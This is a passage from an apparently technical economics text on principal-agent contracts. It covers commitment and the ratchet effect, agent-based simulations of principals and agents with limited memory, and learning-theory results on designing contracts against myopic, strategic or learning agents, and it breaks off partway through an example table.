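The salesman's principal would bring her average earnings back up from 0.87 to 1 if she signed the contract before studying the market, or if she could prove what she found. Ostrizek's firm would go back to evaluating the worker accurately if it could record every result, hide the record from him, and pay all his bonuses at the end. But he dislikes receiving his pay as one large gamble, and if he is impatient, he also dislikes waiting for it.

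In the example of the worker whose ability is uncertain, the principal needs a rule that dismisses anyone whose project fails and that binds even when both parties would prefer to drop it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) make the general point that if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, observing more variables can never hurt them, because the contract can ignore the extra ones. Without that commitment, observing two variables in sequence may reveal too much too early and leave the parties worse off than observing only one.

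To prevent the ratchet effect, the principal has to fix the second period's terms before she sees the first period's result. In the two-period example, she could promise the base pay that suits an even chance of an easy job. Shirking in the first period would then gain the agent nothing in the second, and the first bonus would return to 4. The agent would also have to be bound to stay, because after a bad first result even an agent who had worked would expect to lose 0.17 by staying on those terms.

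A promise not to look at the adviser's recommendation is hardest to keep for Prat's client, because once he has spoken she always gains from finding out what he recommended, and she gains most in the very cases where she should have promised not to look. An institution that keeps the information from her is more credible than her promise. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, suggest that an organisation may deliberately choose a poorly informed monitor. They consider an agent whose pay drops sharply if his observed shirking exceeds some limit. If the check is rough, he has to stay well within the limit to be safe, but if it is precise, he can shirk right up to it.

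## Simulations: principals and agents who learn the environment from memory

Most of the theory so far assumes that both parties know the probability distribution of the environment, even if neither can foresee its value. Patrick Reinwald, Stephan Leitner and Friederike Wall, at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, dropped this assumption in a series of agent-based simulations. These models simulate individual decision-makers who apply fixed rules, and do not solve for an equilibrium. The principal and agent learn about the environment only by remembering earlier periods, and one may remember further back than the other.

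### One period of a simulation

The outcome in each period is

x = 50a + θ,

where a is the agent's effort and θ is a normally distributed shock with mean zero. The contract pays the agent only a share, and the principal is risk-neutral. If the agent's pay is s, his utility is

2(1 − e^(−s/2)) − 0.1a².

Each extra unit of money is worth less to the agent than the last, and his utility from pay stays below 2 however much he earns. With these settings, and an outside option too poor to affect the contract, the best share to give him is only about 2% of the outcome. He then supplies an effort of 1.917, and the outcome averages about 96, of which he receives 1.9.

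The simulated principal doesn't know this solution and has to search for it. Each period has five steps:

1. The principal forecasts the environment as the average of the estimates she remembers. From the forecast she works out the range of efforts she could get from the agent.
2. She draws two efforts at random from this range, compares them with her current target, and adopts the one that promises her the most. She then sets the share that she expects will make the agent choose it.
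3. The agent forecasts the environment as the average of the values he remembers. If the contract is worth accepting, he chooses the effort that is best for him under that forecast.
4. The environment takes its value, and both parties see the outcome.
5. The agent observes the environment and remembers it. The principal subtracts from the outcome what her target effort would have produced, and remembers the remainder as her estimate of the environment.

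Her target is random in the first period. The researchers repeat the sequence for 20 periods and average the results over 700 runs for every combination of settings.

The principal's estimate of the environment is wrong whenever the agent's effort differs from her target. If her target is 1.9 and he supplies 1.7, the outcome is 10 lower than she expected, and she records the environment as 10 worse than it was. Leitner and Wall note that she makes no error when effort equals the target. The equations imply that the two are always equal if both parties start with the same forecast and remember the same number of periods, because their forecasts then stay identical. The agent's ability to observe the environment therefore gives him an advantage only if the two memories differ in length.

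### When one party remembers more

In 2020, Reinwald, Leitner and Wall compared cases where the agent remembers more than the principal with cases where the principal remembers more. They measured effort in the last period as a fraction of the optimum. When the agent had the longer memory, effort reached 0.906 to 0.947 in a stable environment and 0.814 to 0.879 in a turbulent one. Within these ranges, effort was higher when the principal remembered more. When the principal had the longer memory, effort reached about 0.978 in the stable environment and about 0.951 in the turbulent one, and the length of the agent's memory made no difference.

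The three followed this in 2021 with a larger set of simulations that also recorded each party's utility. In these simulations, whose code and data are published as *ProjectSarah*, each party could remember one, three, five or all past periods, and the standard deviation of the environment was 5%, 25% or 45% of the optimal outcome. The agent lost 20% to 60% of the utility he would have had at the optimum, while the principal's utility stayed close to its optimal level. The agent lost less when the principal had a longer memory, but a longer memory of his own did not reduce his loss.

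This is mostly because the principal sets the share. In the linear benchmark without a fixed payment, her best share to offer is 0.5. If she offers a risk-neutral agent 0.35 by mistake, her income falls from 0.25 to 0.2275, a loss of 9%, and his utility falls from 0.125 to 0.061, a loss of 51%. He works less and produces less, but she keeps a larger part of the output, which makes up for most of her loss but doesn't reduce his.

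A share of 0.65 would also leave her 9% worse off, but raise his utility by 69%. The agent therefore suffers from the principal's ignorance only if she tends to set the share too low. She does so in the simulations because she starts from a random target, raises it toward the highest effort she thinks she can get, and has to start again if she overshoots.

The agent's own forecasting errors hurt him much less. He already chooses the effort that is best for him, so a small mistake in either direction hardly changes his utility. With the Klagenfurt utility function and a share of 2%, working 10% too much or too little lowers his utility by less than 1%. If the principal offers a share so low that the agent chooses to work 10% less, the agent's utility falls by 46%.

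The last two columns are rough estimates from the same calculation, not simulation results. They show what each party would lose at the 2020 effort levels, relative to the optimum, if every run had the average effort and the whole shortfall came from a low share.

| Longer memory | Environment | Final effort | Principal's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | stable | 0.906–0.947 | 5–9% | 34–45% |
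| Agent | turbulent | 0.814–0.879 | 11–18% | 50–61% |
| Principal | stable | 0.978 | 2% | 21% |
| Principal | turbulent | 0.951 | 4% | 32% |

The agent's losses run from 21% to 61%, almost the same range as in the 2021 simulations. A principal can set the agent's share 22% below the best one and still get a seemingly near-perfect effort of 0.978, while the agent is a fifth worse off. Effort falls so little because the agent needs money more when his share is low, so he works almost as hard.

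### When both remember equally well

In Leitner and Wall's simulations from 2019 and 2021, both parties have the same memory, which covers one period, three periods or all past periods. The principal's knowledge is also limited because she can't search the whole range of feasible efforts at once. In a local search, she looks only within a region near her current target that covers a tenth, a fifth or a third of the range, and in a global search she looks only outside that region. The standard deviation of the environment ranges from 5% to 65% of the optimal outcome.

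Leitner and Wall report the following final efforts, again as fractions of the optimum, for a principal who leans toward neither kind of search and whose local region covers a fifth of the range:

| Periods remembered | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.824 | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.711 |
| Three | 0.909 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| All | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.902 |

More memory raises effort in every column, while widening the local region has a smaller effect. In the most stable environment, a principal with one period of memory gets effort of 0.743 if the region covers a tenth of the range and 0.829 if it covers a third. With full memory, the same widening raises effort only from 0.960 to 0.966, and in the most turbulent environment it makes no clear difference at any length of memory. Based on this comparison, Leitner and Wall advise firms to build up good information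 about their environment before looking for new ways to do the work.

Even a principal who remembers everything doesn't settle at the optimum, because of what Leitner and Wall call the Sisyphus effect. The principal raises her target step by step toward the highest effort she thinks feasible. If her forecast changes and this limit drops below her target, she has to pick a new target at random from the feasible range and start raising it again. The closer her target is to the limit, the smaller the forecast change needed to make her start over.

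The agent's utility function explains why the principal is in such danger near the optimum. A higher share pays the agent more for each unit of effort, but it also makes him richer, and a richer agent cares less about extra money. Above a share of about 2.1%, the second effect outweighs the first, and he works less. If he expects an average environment, no share can induce an effort above 1.918. The optimal effort is 1.917, so a principal who has found the optimum is almost at the limit of what is feasible.

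Her forecast moves this limit. If she expects a good environment, she expects the agent to be well paid anyway and harder to motivate. Suppose she remembers only the last period, which was one standard deviation better than average. The highest effort she thinks she can get is then 2% below the optimum in the most stable environment. In the most turbulent one it is 27% below, so she would abandon any higher target. If she remembers 19 periods, overestimating the average by one standard error lowers the limit by only 7% in the most turbulent environment.

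Leitner and Wall suggest that a principal could protect herself by leaving a "stability margin" between her target and the limit, and that she might do better to look for a target that is good enough and keep it. A target 7% below the optimum reduces the principal's utility by about 6%, but the lower share that goes with it reduces the agent's by 39%. He would still be better off if the margin prevented enough resets, since each reset is likely to leave him with a much smaller share for several periods.

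An earlier simulation also found the best contract hard to learn. In *Learning by doing vs. learning from others in a principal-agent model*, Arifovic and Karaivanov (2010) studied a principal who tries to learn the best way to share output with agents whose effort she can't see. She knows neither the agents' preferences nor the technology. Arifovic and Karaivanov attributed her difficulties partly to noise and partly to a sudden drop in payoffs at the optimal contract, similar to the edge in the Klagenfurt model. Learning from other principals worked much better than learning from her own experience. The Klagenfurt principal has nobody to copy, so she has to rely on her own memory.

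### Working harder than the optimum

Leitner and Wall call any effort above the full-information optimum excess effort. With the search settings from the table above and a standard deviation of 25%, an agent who remembers one period exerts excess effort 5% of the time, exceeding the optimum by 7.8% on average. An agent who remembers everything does so 13% of the time, but by only 2.8%. In the most turbulent environment, both exert excess effort about 20% of the time, and the excess is 30% with one period of memory and 7% with full memory.

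Longer memory thus makes excess effort smaller but, except in the most turbulent environment, more common. The size depends on the agent's forecast, because an agent who expects a bad period expects to be poor, so extra pay matters more to him. In the most turbulent environment, an agent who remembers only the last period will supply 34% more effort than the optimum for a 2% share if that period was one standard deviation worse than average, and 29% less if it was one standard deviation better. Excess effort becomes more common because a principal with a longer memory has to reset her search less often. Her targets therefore stay near the upper limit, where a slightly pessimistic forecast is enough to push effort past the optimum.

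Leitner and Wall conclude that the principal controls how often the agent overworks but not by how much. The second part of this conclusion is hard to interpret because, in their design, both parties have the same memory and so should make the same forecast. An agent who overworks would then be doing what the principal aimed for. She would have chosen too high a target because she was too pessimistic about the environment, and he would have accepted it for the same reason. In a firm where the two had different information, his overwork could surprise her.

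The simulations also give managers a reason not to read too much into hard work. Both parties are entirely selfish, yet when the environment is turbulent enough, the agent overworks about a fifth of the time because he has misjudged it. Economists often explain effort beyond the minimum as reciprocity, where an employee who receives more than he could earn elsewhere works harder in return. A manager who mistook this agent's effort for gratitude and rewarded it would be responding to a forecasting error that may go the other way next month.

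### What the design builds in

Some of the results would probably change under different assumptions about risk, search or foresight. For example, the environment in these simulations only adds to the outcome, like the orders that the salesman gets without effort, so the agent's forecast matters only because he works less when he expects to be well off. The finding that his memory does not benefit him should not be applied to jobs in which conditions determine how much his work achieves.

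The simulations also largely leave out risk, although the agent's utility function is risk-averse. He forecasts the unknown environment and acts as if the forecast were certain. If he allowed for the risk, he would work about 10% harder for a share of 2% in the most turbulent environment, because extra pay is worth most to him when things go badly. The benchmark leaves out risk as well. According to the data description in *ProjectSarah*, the program multiplies the optimal outcome by a chosen percentage to get the standard deviation, so the optimum can't depend on how variable the environment is. An agent who works 10% more than this optimum in a turbulent environment may therefore not be making a mistake.

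For the same reason, the fall in effort from stable to turbulent environments doesn't support the standard theory, even though the theory also predicts a fall. In the linear benchmark, effort falls because the principal lowers the share to reduce the agent's risk. The simulated principal has no such motive. Effort falls in the simulations because her forecasts are worse in turbulent environments and she has to restart her search more often.

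Leitner and Wall also found that the choice between local and global search matters only if both parties are well informed about the environment. When they remember a single period, a principal who leans toward global search does as well as one who leans toward local search. This seems to follow from how the program chooses between the two. The principal compares her latest estimate of the environment with a threshold that depends on her search tendency and on the mean and standard deviation of the estimates she remembers. If she remembers only one estimate, the standard deviation is zero and the threshold can't vary with her tendency, so the principals in this comparison probably searched in the same way.

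Leitner and Wall also say that the principal searches globally when the environment has been unfavorable to her, and that a higher search tendency makes this more likely, but the inequality in their published rule gives the opposite on both counts. This may be only a misprint, since the effects of search tendency are small, but anyone reproducing the simulations would have to check the code.

In the 2019 simulations, turbulence also helps at first. When both parties remember one period, effort in the most turbulent environment reaches about 0.71 of the optimum by the second period and stays there. Effort in the most stable environment rises more slowly and overtakes that level only after four to ten periods, depending on how wide the local region is. Leitner and Wall suggest that turbulence puts decision-makers under pressure to innovate. A more mechanical explanation is at least as likely.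 When the upper limit drops below the principal's target, the program forces her to search the whole range. A random draw from the whole range is often better than a cautious step away from a bad starting point, but the forced search hurts her once her target is good.

Neither party looks beyond the current period. The agent knows how the principal will interpret the outcome but never tries to mislead her. If he did, he would gain by working harder than she intends, whereas in the ratchet effect the agent gains by holding back.

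Suppose the principal remembers one period, aims for an effort of 1.8 and offers a share of 1.28%, and the environment turns out to be average. If the agent supplies 2.0, the outcome is 10 higher than she expected, and she attributes this to a good environment. She then expects him to be better off next period and harder to motivate, so she offers him 1.61% for the same effort. Overworking lowers his utility by about 0.006, and the higher share raises it by about 0.16. An agent who understood this would overwork regularly, and the principal would overestimate the environment until she noticed.

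To discover such tactics, simulated parties have to learn how to behave, as well as what to expect from the environment. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) contrasts agent-based models, in which the researcher usually specifies the behaviour, with reinforcement learning, in which simulated parties learn what maximises their utility. The fixed rules of the Klagenfurt models make it easy to trace a result to its cause, but they rule out any response that the researchers did not think of.

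### Whether the principal should pay for better information

The Klagenfurt papers reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Leitner and Wall advise firms to prioritize information about the environment over almost everything else. But in *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (2021), Reinwald and his colleagues compare a memory of three periods with an unlimited one, and conclude that the agent alone bears the risk of the environment and that the principal has no reason to improve her memory. If both are right, a firm should collect the information, but the person in charge of the contract will not do so.

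The conflict arises partly because Leitner and Wall judge success by effort, which is a poor measure of how the parties divide the gain. They also improve both parties' memories together, so their simulations can't show whose information raises effort. The 2020 simulations can, and they suggest it is the principal's. Effort is high whenever she remembers more than the agent, however much he remembers, and it suffers when she remembers less. Leitner and Wall's advice is therefore sound for the principal's information, but money spent on the agent's would largely be wasted, at least in a job like this one. Leitner and Wall summarise the work with Reinwald as showing that an agent who invests in information hardly gains from it, because his utility depends so heavily on the principal's choices.

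The claim that the principal has no reason to learn is weaker. It fits the percentages, since she loses little of her utility and the agent loses much of his. But the price of information has to be compared with a gain in money, and the principal's utility in these simulations is about fifty times the agent's pay. Suppose that in a stable environment a better memory raises effort from 0.906 to 0.978 of the optimum. Her utility rises by 7.5%, which is worth 6.4 per period, and his rises by 43%, which is worth only 0.37. She has good reason to buy the information at any price below 6.4, but she would have to pay for nearly all of it because he could not afford to contribute much.

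The principal also bears risk, because she receives 98% of the outcome and therefore 98% of its ups and downs. These don't reduce her utility because the researchers assume she is risk-neutral. A small firm that depended on a single contract would care about them, which would give it another reason to value a forecast.

The comparison can reverse if the agent's share is larger. In the linear example, if the principal mistakenly offers 0.35 instead of 0.5, she loses 0.0225 and the agent loses 0.064, almost three times as much. If the information that would prevent the mistake cost 0.04, she wouldn't buy it, although the two of them together would gain from it. He would be willing to pay for it himself, but the report would help only if he could convince her that it was accurate, and he has a motive to exaggerate because he gains from a higher share. The Klagenfurt simulations use only one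 productivity and one utility function, so they don't show where the comparison reverses.

The simulations also leave out the price of information. Memory is free in all of them, and Leitner and Wall leave the cost of searching for new actions to later work. In their most stable environment, with the narrowest local region, parties who remember one period lose the equivalent of 7 periods of optimal effort over the 20 periods. The loss falls to 3.15 if they remember three periods and to 2.95 if they remember everything. Since the two extra periods bring nearly all of the gain, a principal who had to pay for each additional period would probably stop at three. A longer memory remains useful in more turbulent environments. With a standard deviation of 65%, going from three periods to all of them raises final effort from 0.812 to 0.902 in the table above.

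## Learning theory: what it costs a principal to learn the environment

The principal in the Klagenfurt simulations searches by fixed rules, so her losses may come from those rules as much as from her ignorance. Learning theorists ask how little a principal could lose if she learned as efficiently as possible. In their models, she knows what each outcome is worth to her, but not which actions the agent can take, what they cost him or how they affect the outcome. She can only offer a contract, see the outcome and adjust her next offer.

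Let u(w) be her expected utility from contract w, given how the agent responds to it. Her regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T · u(w*) − [u(w₁) + u(w₂) + … + u(w_T)],

where w* is the contract she would have offered with full knowledge, and w₁ to w_T are the contracts she did offer. Regret is therefore the price of her ignorance. If she has a learning method whose regret cannot exceed 400, she should never pay more than 400 for a report that names the best contract at the outset. If regret grows more slowly than T, her average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

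Most of these models assume a myopic agent, who chooses the action that is best for him under the current contract and ignores how his choice will affect later offers.

### Why a small change can be expensive

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent 0.4. If she offers 0.40, he does it and she earns 0.60. If she offers 0.39, he refuses and she earns nothing. She may therefore learn little about one contract from her results with a nearly identical one. In this case, she can limit her loss by trying payments at intervals of 0.05, because the lowest one he accepts will overpay him by less than 0.05.

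With more than two outcomes, paying more can also make the agent work less. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, paying 3 for the best outcome alone leaves the agent indifferent between moderate and hard work. If he chooses hard work, the principal's expected utility is 3.5. If she adds one cent for the middle outcome, he prefers moderate work, and her expected utility drops to about 2.5.

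Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, found that the principal can safely change any contract by adding to each payment the same fraction of what she would have kept from that outcome. In the example, she keeps 1 from the middle outcome and 4 from the best, so adding 1% of these amounts raises the payments to 0.01 and 3.04. The agent then strictly prefers hard work, and she earns 3.465. Because the addition gives him 1% of her net income, he will change his action only if the new one is at least as good for her, so she can lose at most the 1% she gives away.

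### Searching among contracts

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) treats the search for a contract as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each contract corresponds to one machine. The principal posts tasks on a crowdsourcing platform, where a different worker arrives each round with his own costs and ability. She sees the quality of his work but not his effort.

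The principal first treats the whole range of contracts as one cell and tries only its most and least generous contracts. Suppose that, of any two effort levels, one always gives a better chance of reaching any given quality of outcome. Then no contract in the cell can earn her more than the value she gets under the most generous contract minus the payment she makes under the least generous one. A similar calculation gives the least she could earn. The gap between these limits estimates how much the contracts in the cell might differ in what they earn her.

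In each round she picks the cell with the highest optimistic estimate. Once she has tried a cell often enough that the gap exceeds the sampling error, she splits it into smaller cells. She therefore searches promising regions closely and uses few rounds on the rest.

Ho and colleagues study a case with two levels of effort and two levels of quality. For a well-behaved population of workers, their method's regret grows roughly as T^(3/5), while a principal who tries contracts on a fixed grid cannot guarantee better than T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss over a million rounds is about 4,000 instead of 32,000. In more general cases, they bound regret only against the best contract on a list of candidates, each of which pays at least as much for a better outcome as for a worse one.

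Zhu and colleagues removed these restrictions and showed that, with m possible outcomes, the principal in some cases needs on the order of (1/ε)^(m+2) rounds to bring her average loss down to ε. If the best outcome is worth 1, reducing the loss to 0.1 in these cases takes ten million rounds with five outcomes and a trillion with ten, again ignoring constants. They constructed these cases by dividing the range of contracts into small cubes, each of which leads the agent to a different action, and making one of the actions require slightly less effort from him. The principal has to try cube after cube to find that action.

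Linear contracts are much easier to learn, because raising the agent's share always moves the contract in the safe direction. The principal can try shares at equal intervals and then keep choosing the one with the highest average income so far, plus an allowance for how little she has tried it. Zhu and colleagues prove that her regret is then at most

2 · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3).

For an average loss of 0.1, this comes to about 91,000 rounds, in which she would try 21 shares, from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Halving the loss to 0.05 would take about 876,000 rounds. These figures depend heavily on the constant 2 in the bound, since the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the cube of that constant. They are also worst-case guarantees, so she would learn faster in an easier environment.

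The same formula limits what the principal should pay for information. Over 1,000 rounds, her regret is at most 381, so a report identifying the best share is worth at most that much. Over 91,000 rounds, the limit is about 9,100. A longer relationship makes the information worth more in total but less per round, because she has more time to learn the best share herself. The calculation leaves out whatever she loses by using a linear contract when another kind would be better.

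### When the agent has few options

The hard cases require the agent to have a huge number of possible actions. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that the principal can learn much faster when it repeatedly faces the same agent, or identical ones, with only a few possible actions.

The principal offers one contract many times in a row and records how often each outcome occurs. She uses these frequencies to identify the agent's hidden action. She then tries other contracts and groups those with similar frequencies into regions. If two contracts produce different frequencies, she tests the contract halfway between them and keeps halving the interval until she locates the boundary where the agent switches actions. Whenever she discovers a new action, she restarts her map of these regions, but this can happen only a limited number of times. Once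 the map is finished, she calculates the best contract in each region and picks the best of these. Because the map is slightly inaccurate, she then moves the contract a little in the safe direction.

The number of rounds the principal needs for learning grows roughly as mⁿ/ρ⁴, where m is the number of outcomes, n is the number of actions available to the agent, and ρ is the loss per round she will accept. With ten outcomes, mⁿ is 100 if the agent has two actions and ten billion if he has ten. Halving the acceptable loss multiplies the number of rounds by 16. If she learns the environment first and uses the resulting contract for the remaining rounds, her regret grows as T^(4/5), where T is the total number of rounds.

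Even this method needs a cap on payments. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that without one, no fixed number of rounds is enough in every case. The best contract may pay an enormous sum for some outcome, and a principal who has tried only smaller payments cannot tell that the larger one would work.

Economic assumptions can replace the assumption that the list of actions is short. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) assumes diminishing returns to effort. With identical agents, the number of rounds then grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

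### What one trial of a second contract reveals

A firm could rarely afford thousands of different pay schemes. Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, ask how much it can learn by randomly giving some of its workers a second contract. They give the example of a company that pays teenagers a piece rate to sell knife sets from door to door. If the profit margin is M per set, the piece rate α and average sales a, the company earns (M − α)a per worker. Raising the piece rate slightly changes this by

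(M − α) · da/dα − a.

The company knows everything in this formula except da/dα, the effect of the piece rate on sales, which it cannot learn from its existing records. Suppose the margin is $20, the piece rate is $5, and average sales are 10. If a test with a rate of $5.50 raises average sales to 10.5, then da/dα is about 1 and the formula gives 15 × 1 − 10 = 5, so the company should raise the rate.

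A single test also shows how workers would respond to contracts of a different shape, such as a bonus for reaching a target. As in Holmström's model, a worker's incentive depends on how closely his utility from pay varies with f_a/f, which measures how strongly each output indicates effort. Comparing outputs under the two contracts shows which outputs become more likely when he works harder. If the firm knows how he values money, it can then calculate how much the second contract strengthened his incentive and how much extra effort resulted. Any other small change to the contract affects his effort only through the same incentive, so the firm can predict its effect without trying it.

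Predicting large changes requires two more assumptions. A given percentage increase in the incentive must raise effort by the same percentage at every incentive level, and an extra unit of effort must shift the probabilities of different outputs in the same way at every level of effort.

Georgiadis and Powell tested the method on an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which people did a tedious task under several pay schemes. Using data from two piece rates, they predicted average performance under other piece rates to within 0.66%. When they used piece rates to predict performance under bonuses, or the reverse, the average error was 2.28%. For comparison, performance differed by 6.40% on average between schemes. Georgiadis and Powell estimate that a principal who ran one test and adjusted her contract accordingly would get about 68% of the profit she could gain from full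 knowledge. In a second experiment, with a data-entry task, the figure was about 75%.

Nobody knows the true best contract, so Georgiadis and Powell had to estimate the benchmark for these percentages from the experiments themselves. Each test is one additional contract rather than one additional observation, and the firm needs enough workers on each contract to see how the whole distribution of output changes. This is still far less than the millions of rounds needed in the worst case, mostly because the approach assumes that workers respond smoothly to pay and that the firm already knows how they value money.

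The workers also have to respond honestly during the test, and the ratchet effect may give them reason not to.

### Hidden preferences with visible actions

In all the models above, the principal cannot see the agent's action. Dogan, Shen and Aswani study the case where she sees what he does but not how much he gains from it. For example, a clinic may be able to check whether a patient takes his medicine but not know how much he dislikes taking it. If he skips it when the clinic offers 4 and takes it when the clinic offers 5, the smallest payment that makes taking it worthwhile for him is between 4 and 5.

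In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), the agent can choose among several actions, and the principal attaches a payment to each. If his rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, and her payments are p₁, p₂ and so on, then choosing action 1 over action 2 shows that

r₁ + p₁ ≥ r₂ + p₂.

The principal keeps only those values of the agent's rewards that are consistent with all his past choices. She occasionally offers payments designed to explore his preferences, narrowing the range until she can pay barely enough to get the action she wants. Her regret grows only as √(T log T). The agent's exact knowledge of his own rewards helps her because it makes each of his choices reliable evidence about them.

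It is harder for the principal to learn from an agent who is still finding out what he likes. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) considers an agent who is solving his own bandit problem. He sometimes picks the wrong action by mistake or to experiment, and the principal may misread this as a preference. His mistakes and experiments also add directly to her regret. Dogan and colleagues prove that her regret still grows more slowly than T if he picks wrong actions rarely enough.

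A well-informed agent stops being helpful if he also understands how the principal learns. Dogan and colleagues point out that the agent can earn more by consistently acting as if his rewards were different. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the principal and costs the agent 2. If he refuses every offer below 6, she will conclude that the action costs him 6 and pay him that. All her data will be consistent with this conclusion, and he will keep 4 each time.

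### Making a far-sighted agent act myopically

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies an agent who plans ahead in this way and whose actions are also hidden. In each round he has private information (his type) that affects both parties' payoffs. The principal asks him to report it, but he may lie to influence what she learns. She sees only his reports and her own payoffs.

Their solution relies on the agent's impatience. The principal waits before using new information, so a lie today benefits the agent only much later. Suppose a lie would gain him 1 in every round, starting when she acts on it, and he values each round at 90% of the one before. If she acts in the next round, the lie is worth 9 to him. If she waits 50 rounds, it is worth 0.05, and even a small immediate loss will deter him. With a more patient agent, who values each round at 99% of the one before, she would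 have to wait about 756 rounds to reduce the lie's value to 0.05.

Once the agent is acting almost myopically, the principal can use his reports to estimate his preferences by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities. Wu and colleagues prove that her regret grows roughly as √T, more slowly than in most models with hidden actions. They attribute this to the additional information in his reports. Asking him therefore helps her, even though he would like to mislead her, as long as she can make lying unprofitable.

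### An agent who hides his options

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, work out how much an agent can gain if the principal never suspects him. His actions are hidden, and only he knows which ones he can take. He chooses a set of actions to present to the principal, who believes it is complete and designs the contract that would be best for her if it were. He then takes the action she expects. Deng and Li regard this as the end point of a long learning process, during which he has responded to every trial contract as an agent with that set of actions would.

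The agent can only pretend to have actions whose outcomes he can produce, because the principal can observe how often each outcome occurs. How much he gains from pretending depends on whether she can also check what his actions cost him.

If she can't, he takes the entire first-best surplus. He presents only two options, doing nothing or taking the most valuable action at a cost equal to its expected output. She believes she cannot get the work done for less, so she pays him its full expected value.

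If the principal can check the agent's costs, he must bear any cost he claims. He can still leave out low-cost options or waste effort to raise an action's cost. Deng and Li prove that he can always get at least 1/e (about 37%) of the first-best surplus.

Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and the agent chooses its probability of success, y. In one job this costs him y/2, and in another it costs y²/2. The principal pays only for success. Deng and Li's results give these payoffs:

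| True cost | What the principal relies on | Agent | Principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y/2 | His true options | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| y/2 | Pretended options, costs checked | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| y/2 | Pretended options, costs not checked | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| y²/2 | His true options | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| y²/2 | Pretended options, costs checked | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| y²/2 | Pretended options, costs not checked | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

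In the first job, a principal who knows the true costs offers a share of 0.5, and the agent guarantees success but only breaks even. If he misleads her and she can check his costs, she offers 0.82. He still guarantees success, but keeping up the pretence raises his cost from 0.50 to 0.63, and the extra 0.13 is wasted.

In the second job, the agent's pretence makes the total larger. A principal who knows the true costs again offers a share of 0.5, as in the linear benchmark without a fixed payment, and the project succeeds half the time. Offering more would get more effort, but she would have to give up too much of the income. The agent therefore makes moderate effort look harder than it is. She now believes she must offer 0.59 to get a success rate of one half, which makes the cheaper contracts less attractive, so she offers 0.80. He then works at the first-best level without wasting anything.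 She loses about 0.05, and he gains about 0.17.

For projects that either succeed or fail, Deng and Li prove that the option to mislead never hurts the agent and never helps the principal, though their combined payoff can rise or fall. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small. If the agent's most productive action yields at most ten times as much as his least productive one, excluding doing nothing, Deng and Li's formula guarantees her about 7% of the first-best surplus.

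The principal would not detect the deception from her regret. Her contract is the best possible for the options she believes the agent has, so her regret measured against those options is zero. The guarantees for learning principals assume a myopic agent, so they limit her losses from ignorance but not from an agent who manipulates what she learns. Deng and Li leave out what the agent loses by keeping up the pretence while she is learning, and an impatient agent might not think it worthwhile.

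### Competition among agents

An agent has less reason to hold back if the principal can replace him. In *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024), a university endowment chooses among several fund managers, whose effort it cannot see, or puts its money in an index fund. It offers every manager the same contract and uses a bandit algorithm to decide whom to hire each round. The algorithm is monotone, meaning better results can only raise a manager's chance of being hired again.

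Each manager therefore has two reasons to work, his current pay and the prospect of future rounds. Collina and colleagues prove that he works at least as hard as he would under a guaranteed contract for the whole period. In the long run, the endowment does at least as well on average as if it had known from the start which manager was best and given him such a contract. This holds even if the managers are wrong about how markets will behave.

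The contract in this result may require a manager to pay the endowment after a bad round. To avoid this, the endowment can keep a running account for each manager, pay him at the end and forgive any debt. Forgiveness could weaken the incentives of a manager who expects to end in debt. Collina and colleagues show that this problem becomes negligible if the endowment chooses managers with an algorithm that is both monotone and no-swap-regret, because the endowment then won't keep hiring a manager who loses it money.

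Managers who get good results in this model are given more work and never a less generous contract, so they have no reason to hide their ability. But the endowment learns only whom to hire, not which contract to offer. The result also assumes that managers do not react to one another's past behaviour, which rules out an agreement among them to reduce their effort.

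## Learning theory: a knowing principal facing an agent who learns

Suppose the principal knows the agent's options, their costs and their effects, but the agent has to learn from experience which effort is best for him. She can work out the best fixed contract at the start, so she has no regret from learning. How the agent learns determines whether she can earn more than that contract would give her.

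### An agent who follows the record

Guruganesh and colleagues' mean-based agent favours the actions with the best record. Let σᵢ be the total that action i would have earned him so far. His algorithm is mean-based if, whenever

σᵢ < σⱼ − γT

for some other action j, he chooses i with probability at most γ. Here T is the number of rounds, and γ shrinks toward zero as T grows. With 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, he almost never picks an action that trails the best one by more than 10. Many standard algorithms work this way. One is multiplicative weights, which raises an action's weight by a fixed percentage for every unit it would have earned.

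Suppose the principal pays the agent a share of the outcome. If action i costs cᵢ and produces Rᵢ on average, its record after t rounds is t(ᾱRᵢ − cᵢ), where ᾱ is the average share she has offered so far. The agent therefore acts as if today's share were the average of all past shares, with early offers counting as much as recent ones. The Klagenfurt agent with unlimited memory averages past environments, rather than past pay, in a similar way.

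### Dropping the share to zero

In the earlier example from Guruganesh and colleagues, the project is worth 1, and the agent chooses among three effort levels that cost 0, 1/6 and 1/2 and complete the project with probability 0, 1/2 and 1, respectively. The principal does best by giving the agent a fixed share of either 1/3 or 2/3, and earns 1/3 per round with either share.

Suppose instead that she offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, and then nothing. The agent's records are roughly as follows:

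| | Idling | Moderate work | Hard work |
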